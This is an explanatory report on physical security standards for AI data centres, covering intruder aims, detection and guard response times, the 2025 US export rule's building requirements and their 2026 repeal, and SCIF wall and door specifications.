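# Physical security standards for AI data centres: server halls, perimeter detection and guard response

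## What AI data centres hold and how physical protection works

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Physical security uses fences, walls, locks, sensors, cameras and guards to protect it from people who turn up in person. Software defences against network attacks are separate. Armies, nuclear regulators and intelligence agencies have written standards for physical security for decades. The US government recently extended part of this tradition to AI data centres in an export rule on advanced chips.

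*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a lecture from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, lists three questions to answer before designing a system: what needs protecting, against what threat, and how much protection is enough.

### What stands in an AI data centre

The most expensive things on the site are the accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) designed for AI calculations. Operators buy them by the rack, a cabinet taller than a person. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in 18 trays, weighs nearly 4,000 pounds and draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, ten times as much as a conventional rack. Using recent purchase orders, Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the price at just under $5 million, or about $5.7 million once the rack is running. The trays account for about 87% of the value, so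 each is worth roughly $240,000.

Other estimates are higher. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites an industry source who puts the GB300 rack at $6 million to $6.5 million. The same source reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million for the rack's successor, Vera Rubin, which also has 72 GPUs and 36 processors. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $7.8 million for the successor. Nvidia has never confirmed a list price.

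A large site holds thousands of these racks. The research institute Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A gigawatt is enough for about 7,000 GB300 racks. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost more than $100 billion when complete. Its *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

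*Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the US security industry's trade body, puts physical security at 5% or less of the construction budget, and sometimes below 1% when the biggest companies build at scale. On Epoch's figures, 1% of the cost of everything except the computing hardware would be $140 million per gigawatt.

The models are worth protecting separately from the machines. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. They are stored on drives and, while the model runs, in the accelerators' memory as well. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes at common precisions, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

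The server hall, the room where the accelerators run, is surrounded by supporting infrastructure: substations, backup power, pumps, chillers, network cables, and the rooms where those cables connect to outside carriers. Much of this infrastructure is outdoors and impossible to hide. Epoch finds data centres and estimates their size by looking for their cooling equipment in satellite images.

### Four aims of an intruder

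An intruder could want to steal chips, copy model weights, tamper with hardware, or wreck the facility. These aims differ in how long the intruder must stay and whether they need to escape, and a system that works well against one may do little against another.

Stealing chips in bulk takes longest. In February 2011, as many as 15 people with rifles and handguns stormed the loading dock of Unigen, a memory manufacturer in Fremont, California. They tied up employees and spent half an hour loading chips into a truck, according to HeraldNet's *Five charged in memory chip robbery*. The Register (2011) valued the 1.7 million stolen chips at $37 million. Half an hour is a reasonable estimate for an AI site too, since thieves there would have to pull heavy trays one at a time or move racks of nearly two tons. They would also have to leave with the hardware, so guards who arrive late can still stop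 them at the gate.

So far thieves have mostly targeted trucks and warehouses, which are less secure than server halls and which data centre building standards do not protect. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that Overhaul, a supply chain security firm, has recorded more than $150 million in AI cargo losses, and describes the theft of over $7 million in Nvidia chips from a Californian warehouse the day before delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* cites an NBC report that more than $100 million in equipment has been stolen on the road since June 2026.

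Copying weights is quicker. An intruder who found unencrypted files and a working port could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second. The intruder would then have to get the data out, but not necessarily by carrying it. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) warns in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) that people could pass material out of a secure area through small ducts, and recommends covering them with mesh. Copying also leaves the original files in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft.

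An intruder who adds a listening device or swaps a component has to leave unnoticed and without a trace, because the tampering gains nothing if staff find it the next morning. Plugging something into a port might take less than a minute, and opening a tray to alter a board perhaps tens of minutes, though these are guesses and NPSA gives no durations. NPSA's usual advice, which applies to forcible attacks, is to deter, detect and delay the attacker as early as possible. For both kinds of secret attack, it instead advises owners to put barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as they can, and to prioritise detecting the attacker over delaying them.

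Sabotage can take minutes or seconds, and a saboteur who accepts arrest does not need to escape. Nor does a saboteur have to reach the accelerators. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the former White House cyber official Anthony Ferrante says an attacker could shut down all the computers through the cooling, fire suppression or access control systems. Attackers can also strike without entering the site. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East and caused temporary outages. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $23 million a day. Electricity makes up well under a tenth of that, so nearly all of the cost continues when the computers are down.

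### From the fence to the rack

Physical protection works if guards reach an intruder before the attack is complete. Suppose an intruder with tools wants to smash a rack in the server hall. They must get over the fence, cross 600 feet of open ground, and go through an outer door and then a hardened inner door. *UFC 4-021-02* (2013), the US Department of Defense (DoD) manual for electronic security systems, gives time ranges for a similar path. At the midpoints of those ranges, the whole attack takes 8 minutes and 39 seconds.

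| Step | Time it takes | Time left once it is done |
|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 9 s | 8 min 30 s |
| Cross the open ground | 1 min | 7 min 30 s |
| Force the outer door | 1 min 30 s | 6 min |
| Force the inner door | 3 min | 3 min |
| Work at the rack | 3 min | none |

Detection starts when a sensor on the fence picks up the climb and sends an alarm. A deer could set off the same alarm, so someone has to look at the camera picture and decide whether a threat exists, which is how Sandia National Laboratories (2024) describe assessment. Aragon counts assessment as part of detection, which makes sense because guards don't move on an alarm that nobody believes. Meanwhile, the open ground and the two doors slow the intruder down, which is called delay. Response covers the call to the guards, their journey, and what they do on arrival.

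Guards who reach the server hall five minutes after the alarm have more than three minutes to spare, but guards who take eleven minutes arrive after the rack has been destroyed. DoD uses these two response times in its example.

If the sensor is removed from the fence and the only alarm is a switch that triggers when the inner door opens, the guards arrive two minutes late. The fence, the ground and the doors delay the intruder for as long as before, and the guards are still five minutes away, but the intruder needs only three more minutes after the alarm. The first five and a half minutes of climbing, running and prying don't help the defenders, because nobody knows yet that there is an intruder.

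The central rule of the field is that delay counts only after detection. The current edition of the manual, DoD's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), counts delay from the moment a sensor or a person detects the intruder. Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, reports that Mary Lynn Garcia, whose textbook DoD recommends for delay times, considers barriers ineffective without a good chance of detection. Detection must therefore happen by what Aragon calls the critical detection point, the last point on a path at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. For guards five minutes away, it is the opening of the outer door, with six minutes left. For guards eleven minutes away, this path has no such point, and only stronger barriers or faster guards, not more sensors, would create one.

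Whether guards arrive in time depends on what the intruder is trying to do. If a crew needs half an hour to load trays, guards eleven minutes away will catch them at work even if the first alarm comes from the inner door. The same guards would also interrupt someone who needs 17 minutes to copy a terabyte. Designers therefore choose between two strategies, which DoD named containment and denial in the 2013 edition. Under containment, the owner accepts that an intruder may reach the asset and relies on guards to arrive soon afterwards. This can be good enough for protecting chips. Denial means stopping the intruder before any contact with the asset, and it is the only strategy that saves the rack from a saboteur who needs three minutes. It requires early detection, long delay and a fast response together, and DoD warns that the cost may be very high.

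Guards who arrive in time may still fail to stop the intruder. Two unarmed guards, for example, could have reached the Unigen loading dock within a minute and made very little difference. Aragon distinguishes interruption, which is reaching the intruder before they have finished, from neutralisation, which is stopping them, and calls neutralisation very difficult to measure.

### Alarms indoors and alarms at the fence

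An intrusion detection system, or IDS, covers the inside of a building. It consists of sensors such as door switches and motion detectors, a control unit that gathers their signals, and a monitored line that carries the alarm to someone on duty. A perimeter intrusion detection system, or PIDS, detects intruders at or near the site boundary, with sensors on the fence, in the ground or across open land. The DoD manual, however, calls both systems "IDS" and distinguishes them only by the words "interior" and "exterior perimeter".

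On the path above, a PIDS raises the alarm with about eight and a half minutes left, and door switches do so with six or three. But weather, terrain and wildlife affect outdoor sensors and cause nuisance alarms, which are set off by something real but harmless. DoD requires perimeter sensors only where regulations for a particular asset call for them. Elsewhere they are optional and can serve, for instance, as one layer of security in depth, the practice of surrounding a secure room with several controls that an intruder has to get past.

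### What a standard can demand

A design standard specifies what to build, while a performance standard specifies a result and lets the owner decide how to achieve it. The 2025 DoD manual uses both. It requires a specific grade of door switch for certain secure rooms, and suggests as a reasonable goal that motion sensors detect an intruder within four steps of entering. The American export rule also uses both, banning windows and setting a 15-minute response time.

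Design rules are easy to inspect because an inspector can see, for example, whether a wall has a window. But a site can comply with every design rule and still have guards reach an intruder too late, because nobody has checked how the parts work together. Performance rules come closer to what matters, and Dunton says data centre owners are moving from specifying products to specifying results. These rules still need honest testing and a good choice of what to test. Dunton describes cameras mounted 18 feet up that owners expected to recognise faces, and warns of gates that pass their impact test but that staff cannot supervise from the control system. In most cases, no outside authority checks a site's security. Bloomberg Government reported that, as of April 2026, data centre owners largely set their own security requirements.

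The export rule uses an existing design standard, the one for the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF (pronounced "skiff"). A SCIF is a room that the US government has accredited for its most closely held intelligence. The rules for SCIFs cover walls, doors, openings and alarms in great detail, and DoD publishes a manual, UFC 4-010-05, on planning and building them.

SCIF rules were probably chosen over those for bank vaults or nuclear plants because they exist to protect information, which a spy can copy without removing anything, and model weights pose the same problem. Another likely reason is that the manual was public and specific enough for an operator abroad to build from and for an inspector to check. Some of the rules don't fit data centres well. A SCIF can be an ordinary office, while a server hall full of 140-kilowatt racks needs large openings for power, cooling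 and cables. NPSA advises owners to put grilles or cages on any duct big enough for a person to crawl through.

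## The American rules that set physical standards for AI data centres

The SCIF rules reached commercial data centres through export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which American technology may go abroad and who may receive it. BIS cannot regulate how a company in Malaysia or Portugal builds a server hall, but it can block the export of American accelerators to that site. In January 2025 it used that power to set a building standard for data centres.

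The physical standard is in paragraph 14 of BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an annex to the US export regulations with 19 numbered paragraphs of conditions for data centre operators. BIS never enforced its requirements, and in November 2026 it repealed the rule that had introduced them. Even so, they are probably the most specific physical requirements that an American regulator has published for commercial AI sites.

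### What paragraph 14 required

Clause (f) of the paragraph applied to every data centre in the programme. It required:

- compliance with sections 3-4.4.1, 3-4.6.10 and 3-4.17.3 of UFC 4-010-05, the DoD manual for SCIFs, which concern the construction of a secure room and its alarms;
- no windows in "server core areas";
- either a roving guard patrol at all hours of every day of the year, or a PIDS "with a 15-minute response time".

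BIS did not define "server core areas", a term it used only for the window ban. An operator could not tell from the text whether the SCIF sections applied to the server hall alone or to the whole building, and the difference in cost would be considerable on a large campus. BIS also cited the manual without an edition date, so the same three references would lead to different requirements if DoD renumbered its sections. It is also unclear from the wording when the 15 minutes start and whether they apply to patrols.

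Most of paragraph 14 concerns information security. Operators had to meet NIST 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal information systems, at the FedRAMP High level. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own use, and High is its strictest tier. The catalogue mostly covers software, accounts and procedures, but one chapter covers physical access, visitors, power and fire.

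BIS then added nine controls by number, two of which concern the building directly. PE-3(3) requires guards around the clock at access points. CA-8(3) requires penetration testing of the facility, in which testers try to get past the physical controls at its entrances.

A test of this kind could have caught failures that design rules miss. Testers who climb the fence at night find out whether the sensor works, whether anyone believes the alarm and how long the guards take to arrive. But NIST lets each operator decide how often to test and whether to warn the staff, and BIS did not specify either. An operator could have complied by running an announced test of the front entrance, which would show very little about how the guards respond.

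Clause (a) required operators to treat advanced model weights, and secret techniques for training them, as "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the federal classification scheme, this means that a loss of any of the three could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The three terms roughly match three of the intruder's aims, since copying weights breaches confidentiality, tampering breaches integrity, and sabotage ends availability. The scheme does not cover the theft of chips, because it classifies information rather than hardware.

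Clause (b) required an outside assessor to attest every year that the operator complied. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. On a plain reading, the attestation covered only the NIST controls, not the walls, windows and patrols of clause (f). The operator had to monitor those itself, report any failure to BIS and keep records for five years. BIS could audit the site, but it would have needed people abroad who could judge whether a wall met a SCIF specification.

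Clause (c) required procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not define seizure. It probably had in mind a host government or an armed group taking over the whole site, since other parts of the supplement deal with ordinary theft. Fences and guards do little against a government, especially where the armed responders are its own police. Useful procedures would have to work without guards, for example by remotely wiping the weights or disabling the chips. Clause (d) also required software and hardware that detects and defeats tampering.

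Clause (e) required a security plan based on four analyses:

| Analysis | What the operator had to assess |
|---|---|
| Threat | An adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunity |
| Vulnerability | How open a procedure, building, system or policy is to attack |
| Probability | How likely an attack or incident is |
| Consequence | The loss, in money, resources or effect on the mission |

Suppose, for example, that an operator puts the chance of a successful attack on its cooling plant at 1% a year, and expects such an attack to shut a one-gigawatt site for 30 days. At the $23 million a day that Epoch AI's figures imply for such a site, the shutdown would cost $690 million, so the expected loss is $6.9 million a year. An operator thinking only of its own costs would not spend more than that each year to remove the risk. The 1% is the least reliable of these figures, because there have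 been hardly any attacks on AI data centres from which to estimate it.

BIS required operators to carry out the analyses but not to reach any particular conclusion. Clause (f) set a minimum that applied whatever they found. An operator could have concluded that a saboteur needs three minutes in the server hall and still met clause (f) with guards 15 minutes away.

### Conditions on trucks, staff and network connections

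The supplement also covered risks that a secure building does not address. Under paragraph 16, on hardware in transit, the operator had to agree a shipment security plan with the chip supplier, use vetted carriers, record who held the goods at each stage, and inspect them on arrival. It had to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. It also had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility twice a year, including those it had lost, which should have revealed the theft of a tray within months.

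Paragraph 18 required operators to check everyone who had unescorted access to the building against US sanctions lists. Operators also had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or of a country in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. As written, these rules applied to guards and cleaners as well as engineers. Operators also needed a programme to detect insiders who might misuse their access.

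For the most advanced models, paragraph 15 required dedicated storage devices that no other organisation used. It also limited how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, which it had to review and secure against extraction.

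A one-terabyte model would take six months to leak at about 63 kilobytes per second. The portable drive in the earlier example is about 16,000 times as fast, so an intruder at an unprotected port could copy in 17 minutes what paragraph 15 is meant to keep from leaking over the network in six months. This is a good reason to cover network limits and a secure server hall in the same standard.

### Who had to comply, and what they gained

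No company had to accept these conditions. They were the price of a status that made it easier to buy chips.

Exporters normally need a licence to send controlled goods to a restricted destination. Since 2007, BIS has let some approved foreign buyers, called validated end users (VEUs), receive goods without one. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the scheme to data centres. According to Nixon Peabody (2024), a law firm, the Data Center VEU covered nearly everything on the US control list that a specified data centre needed, apart from a category of military items. BIS meant to admit companies with very strong export and security controls, but it had not publicly named any when the programme began.

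*Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the section of BIS's regulations that governs the programme, allowed a holder of VEU status to move chips within a country only to another of its own authorised sites. BIS therefore had a reason to care how securely each building held its chips, and in 2024 it assessed this separately for each applicant.

The fixed minimum came with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. This rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and limited how much computing power most countries could import. It also made VEU status far more valuable, because holders could build under a standing authorisation. The rule divided the status in two:

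- Universal VEU status was open to companies from the United States and 18 close allies and partners. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, an official notice to exporters, describes it as a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, except in Macau and the D:5 countries.
- National VEU status covered a particular country. It was also open to companies from outside the allied group, provided that their government had an arrangement with Washington.

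A company with universal status could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million GB300 accelerators could therefore put 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates, for example. These would fill about 970 racks, worth nearly $5 billion, or roughly a seventh of what a one-gigawatt site holds. Walls, alarms and a few patrols would have cost little by comparison.

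A company could qualify by showing either that it had met the security standards or that it had a credible plan to meet them, so BIS could approve it before construction. If the company later failed to comply, BIS could revoke its status in one country or everywhere and refuse further licences.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the standard applied inside the United States. Paragraph 14 covered "the VEU's datacenters" without limiting them to foreign ones. On a literal reading, an American company that wanted universal status would have had to bring its domestic sites up to the SCIF sections as well. BIS may have meant only the sites that received chips under the authorisation, but it never had to clarify this.

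### From the 2025 rule to its repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with a general compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the supplement, which set the baseline security duties, would not take effect until 15 January 2026, according to an analysis published by JD Supra (2025). The later date gave operators about a year, instead of four months, to rebuild walls and hire guards.

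On 13 May 2025, two days before the general deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the decision to protests from industry and US allies.

The press release did not repeal the regulation, however. The physical requirements took effect on schedule in January 2026, eight months after BIS had promised not to enforce them, and the supplement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026. Some descriptions therefore present it as law in force, which is legally correct, although nobody faced a penalty for ignoring it.

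Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on the limits of its non-enforcement promise. The promise did not cover advanced chips bound for D:5 countries or Macau, or for companies with headquarters or a parent there. These exceptions did not affect the building standard, because such companies could not become Data Center VEUs under the 2025 rule.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that, according to the government's published agenda, would rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. A replacement was to provide a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI securely abroad. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS withdrew the final rule about two weeks later.

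Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had challenged how Commerce dropped the rule. In November 2025 she asked the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Under the Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. If the press release was a rule, Commerce should have submitted it.

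GAO addressed the question in decision B-337935, issued in May 2026. The dispute was procedural, and neither answer could have removed paragraph 14 from the code or made BIS enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury, which analysed the decision, said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A data centre operator had to either spend money on a standard that BIS had disowned or trust that BIS would not reverse its position.

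BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the repeal formal. This interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies at once, while the agency is still taking comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

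The repeal is one part of the new rule, which is mainly about who uses the chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located in a third country even if it could not have imported them. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will supply such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips reach this threshold. Physical security does not prevent this sort of access, because the customer uses the chips remotely.

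### Whether the building standard survives

BIS writes in its summary of the November rule that it "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule". The summary does not name Supplement No. 10, but the supplement has probably been removed. The code lists only the January 2025 rule as the source of its text, and BIS amended ten parts of the regulations, including part 748, which contains the supplement.

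Morrison Foerster writes, a little more cautiously, that BIS removed "most of" the 2025 rule. It names two surviving provisions, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made products. Neither concerns how a data centre is built.

The supplement would hardly work now even if some of its text had survived. Its restrictions on model weights depend on an export category, ECCN 4E091, that BIS has abolished. Its geographic limits depend on another annex's list of allied countries, and BIS deleted that list too, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

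The status of the Data Center VEU programme is less certain. BIS created it three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so undoing the 2025 changes could restore the 2024 version, in which BIS judged each applicant's security individually. Gayed, who writes for investors, reports that BIS removed "the Data Center VEU framework" from the regulations, which suggests that the whole programme has ended. But he also describes the change as the removal of the programme's "cap structure", and the caps date from 2025, so his account is also consistent with a return to the 2024 version.

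Whether or not the 2024 programme is still open, an operator does not have to meet the window ban, the SCIF sections or the 15-minute response time unless BIS includes them in an individual approval. If the programme is open, the operator can apply for approval of a particular site and must satisfy BIS that the site is secure. If it has closed, the operator needs licences or an exemption.

### What binds operators now

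BIS now imposes physical security abroad mainly through individual licences, which are required for only some destinations. Repealing the worldwide licence requirement freed most exports to allied countries from licensing, and so from any conditions a licence might contain. BIS has added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to others. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without showing BIS its physical security arrangements, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence.

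Exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf states need a US licence, and these states are building some of the largest AI sites outside the United States and China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, enough for about 490 racks worth some $2.4 billion. The department said both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. US law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential.

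The licences may contain something like clause (f), or something stricter, because officials who already had a list of physical requirements would have had little reason to write a new one. This is a guess, and outsiders cannot compare the guards and alarms at a Gulf site with what its licence requires. The 2025 standard, by contrast, was published, so operators, insurers and critics could all read it.

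One published rule on chips for China still mentions physical security. In January 2026, BIS (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export H200-class chips to China and Macau, and began reviewing applications case by case if they met certain conditions. Pillsbury lists the physical security of the chips among the requirements for the end user, along with customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The list refers to procedures the recipient has adopted, which suggests that the recipient chooses the measures and BIS decides whether they are adequate.

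Export licences do not apply when a US company buys US chips inside the country. Cloud providers that sell to federal agencies still need FedRAMP approval, which requires them to meet the physical controls in NIST 800-53 for the systems those agencies use. An AI company that trains models for its own purposes has no such obligation.

Congress has legislated on the physical protection of federal data centres, but not of privately owned ones such as commercial AI campuses. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, passed in December 2023 as part of the annual defence bill, directed the White House budget office to set minimum requirements for new federal data centres, including protection against physical intrusion, power failures and natural disasters. The Act itself does not specify wall construction or response times, and Congress set it to expire on 30 September 2026.

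## Walls, doors and windows of the server hall

Two of the three manual sections that BIS cited in its 2025 export rule cover walls (section 3-4.4.1) and emergency exits (section 3-4.6.10). Both references match the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), the current edition of UFC 4-010-05. They don't match the earlier edition (Department of Defense, 2013), where section 3-4.4 covers soundproofing, so BIS must have used the current one.

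The manual mostly repeats rules from other documents. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2026) marks it "not policy" in a list of documents for SCIF builders. The manual's wall requirements come from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), usually known as the IC Tech Spec. A newer version of that specification overrides the manual as soon as the intelligence community adopts it.

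*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) reports that the intelligence community overhauled its SCIF rules in 2025 and now requires shielding against radio signals in walls, ceilings and doors. The Security Industry Association (2026) instead describes a January 2025 memo requiring SCIFs in the United States to meet the intelligence community's directive by the end of 2028. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but if the first is right, an operator who followed the 2023 manual would have been building to an outdated standard.

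### The wall from slab to slab

SCIF designers have to secure the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, since a strong wall is little use if someone can get in by lifting the ceiling. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires all these surfaces to form a barrier to forced, covert and surreptitious entry. Forced entry leaves obvious damage, covert entry leaves signs that a trained inspector could find, and surreptitious entry is meant to leave no signs.

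Walls must run from the true floor (the structural slab) to the true ceiling (the underside of the slab or roof above). Many data centres have raised floors or suspended ceilings, and a wall that stops at either leaves a gap that an intruder could crawl through. Builders must also fix the wall to the floor and ceiling, seal the joints on both sides, and paint the whole surface evenly, including the parts that are normally hidden. Even paint makes a breach harder to hide, because an intruder who patches a hole has to match the finish.

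The Department of Defense also asks designers to keep the space next to the wall clear enough to inspect the wall later. This is difficult in an AI server hall because pipes, power lines and cable trays take up much of the space above the racks.

The IC Tech Spec describes four main constructions:

- Wall A, the standard wall, has studs 3⅝ inches deep and three layers of ⅝-inch gypsum board, one outside and two inside. Sound-absorbing fill goes between the studs.
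- Wall B adds a steel mesh, which builders weld or screw to the inner side of the studs every six inches.
- Wall C has half-inch plywood instead of the mesh, glued and screwed to the studs behind the inner gypsum board.
- A vault has walls, floor and ceiling of reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick. Where the structure rules out concrete, quarter-inch steel plate can replace it.

If a data centre building must be non-combustible, the plywood in Wall C has to be treated with fire retardant.

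Much of the detail in these designs is meant to contain sound. Engineers rate a wall by its Sound Transmission Class (STC), which measures how well it blocks airborne sound. The basic SCIF requirement is STC 45, at which loud speech inside the room is faint outside and cannot be understood. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing need STC 50, which requires a fourth layer of gypsum board. Because installed walls rarely perform as well as laboratory samples, the manual calls for products that score five points above the required rating in the lab.

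The Intelligence Community requires acoustic protection only in SCIFs where people discuss secrets. The protection is meant to stop people outside from overhearing a conversation by accident, not to defeat microphones. The 2013 edition of the Department of Defense's guidance named the "casual passerby" as the person to guard against.

Nobody needs to discuss secrets in a server hall, and fan noise would make it hard. An operator could therefore leave out the acoustic seals, the fourth layer of board and the sound baffles in the ducts without making the chips or the weights less secure. The full-height walls, the fixings and the even paint are still useful, especially against an intruder who wants to tamper with hardware and leave no trace.

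### How the wall type depends on use and place

The manual's Table A-1 sets the minimum wall construction for each kind of SCIF, which depends partly on how staff handle classified material there. Open storage allows them to leave it on desks or shelves overnight, while closed storage requires them to lock it in government-approved safes. A room in continuous operation is staffed day and night, and a secure working area is for using classified material but not storing it.

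Outside the United States, the minimum standard depends on a threat category that the US government assigns. Category I covers vulnerable buildings in places with a high or critical threat of technical spying, Category II covers less vulnerable buildings where the threat is high, and Category III covers places where the threat is low or medium.

| Use of the room | United States | Abroad, Category I | Abroad, Categories II and III |
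|---|---|---|---|
| Open storage | Wall B or C; Wall A with security in depth | Vault | Wall B or C |
| Closed storage | Wall A | Wall B or C | Wall B or C |
| Continuous operation | Wall A | Wall B or C | Wall A |
| Secure working area | Wall A | Not authorised | Wall A |

Security in depth reduces the cost of walls only in the top left cell of the table. In the United States, an open-storage room that already sits behind other controls can have a standard wall instead of an enhanced one. Either a fence with a controlled gate or a building with its own access controls and alarms counts as security in depth. Abroad, security in depth is compulsory, and the minimum walls in the table already assume it.

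Open storage is the closest match for a server hall, although no row fits exactly. The weights sit on drives and in accelerator memory, and the racks that hold them are not safes. Encrypting the drives would make the hall a little more like closed storage, but the accelerators usually need unencrypted weights while a model runs. An operator could also argue for continuous operation because a large data centre has staff on site at all hours, but that argument is weak if the hall itself is often empty.

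Abroad, the choice between continuous operation and open storage greatly affects the construction required. A hall that counts as continuous operation in a Category III country needs three sheets of gypsum board on studs, while the same hall treated as open storage in a Category I country needs a concrete vault. The operator cannot look up which category applies, because the United States classifies the categories as secret.

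A private data centre abroad would struggle to qualify for open storage. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that open storage should be allowed overseas only if Americans with security clearances are in the building around the clock. A hall run by local staff could not meet that condition, whatever its walls were made of. BIS did not ask operators to obtain SCIF accreditation, so the condition did not apply to them, but they also had no published rule for choosing among the walls.

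### What the cited wall paragraph requires

Section 3-4.4.1, the paragraph BIS cited, is titled "Perimeter Wall Variations" and contains no wall standard of its own. Its first part describes the drawings of Walls A, B and C as suggestions and allows builders to vary the technique as long as the wall meets the security standards.

The second part covers walls that have to be stronger for ordinary structural reasons. For example, a tall wall may need thicker studs to keep it from bending, and an outside wall may need deeper ones to hold insulation. SCIF policy normally requires a waiver for exceeding a standard as well as for falling short of it, but according to the paragraph, these thicker walls should not need one.

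The manual sets out the duties one level up, in section 3-4.4, which requires full-height walls, solid attachment and sealed joints. The site security manager chooses the wall type with the approval of an accrediting official, the government officer who signs off each SCIF. Read literally, BIS's citation covers the permission to vary a wall but omits the requirement to build one.

BIS can hardly have meant that. It may have wanted operators to use the suggested walls, and so cited the paragraph that names all three. It may also have chosen the paragraph for its flexibility, since server halls are often taller than offices and builders abroad use different materials. Either way, a cautious operator would have followed all of section 3-4.4.

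They would then have had no accrediting official. In a real SCIF project, this person sponsors the room from the start, approves the wall type and sound rating, and decides whether an unusual solution is good enough. BIS did not give this role to anyone, not even the annual outside assessor.

The safest course would have been to choose Wall B or C, either of which is enough for every case in the table except open storage in Category I. An operator could also have relied on masonry, because Section 3-4.4 accepts an existing wall of brick, concrete or similar material in place of the suggested designs. A data centre with a concrete shell may already have much of what it needs. The operator could then have recorded the reasons for the choice, photographed the inside of the walls before closing them up, and submitted the file to BIS. The manual recommends such photographs because an inspector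 cannot otherwise see how a finished wall was built.

BIS also left out the SCIF rules on who does the building. Outside the United States, American companies normally have to carry out the general construction with American citizens, and workers with security clearances have to close up and finish the walls. The rules exist because a builder can hide a listening device or leave a weak spot that no later inspection will find. Under clause (f), a local contractor could build the entire hall. This made the standard far more practical for an operator in Malaysia, but it also removed one of a SCIF's main protections against a foreign intelligence service.

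### Doors and emergency exits

Section 3-4.6.10 is more demanding than the wall paragraph. An emergency exit must have:

- no handle, lock or other hardware on the outside;
- a deadbolt for pedestrian doors that the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, has approved;
- an alarm that works at all hours, with a local sounder.

The manual also recommends delayed egress, in which the door opens only some seconds after someone pushes the bar, as long as the design meets the American life safety code. This gives staff time to react to someone leaving with a tray of accelerators. An operator outside the United States would have to check whether local fire law allows the delay.

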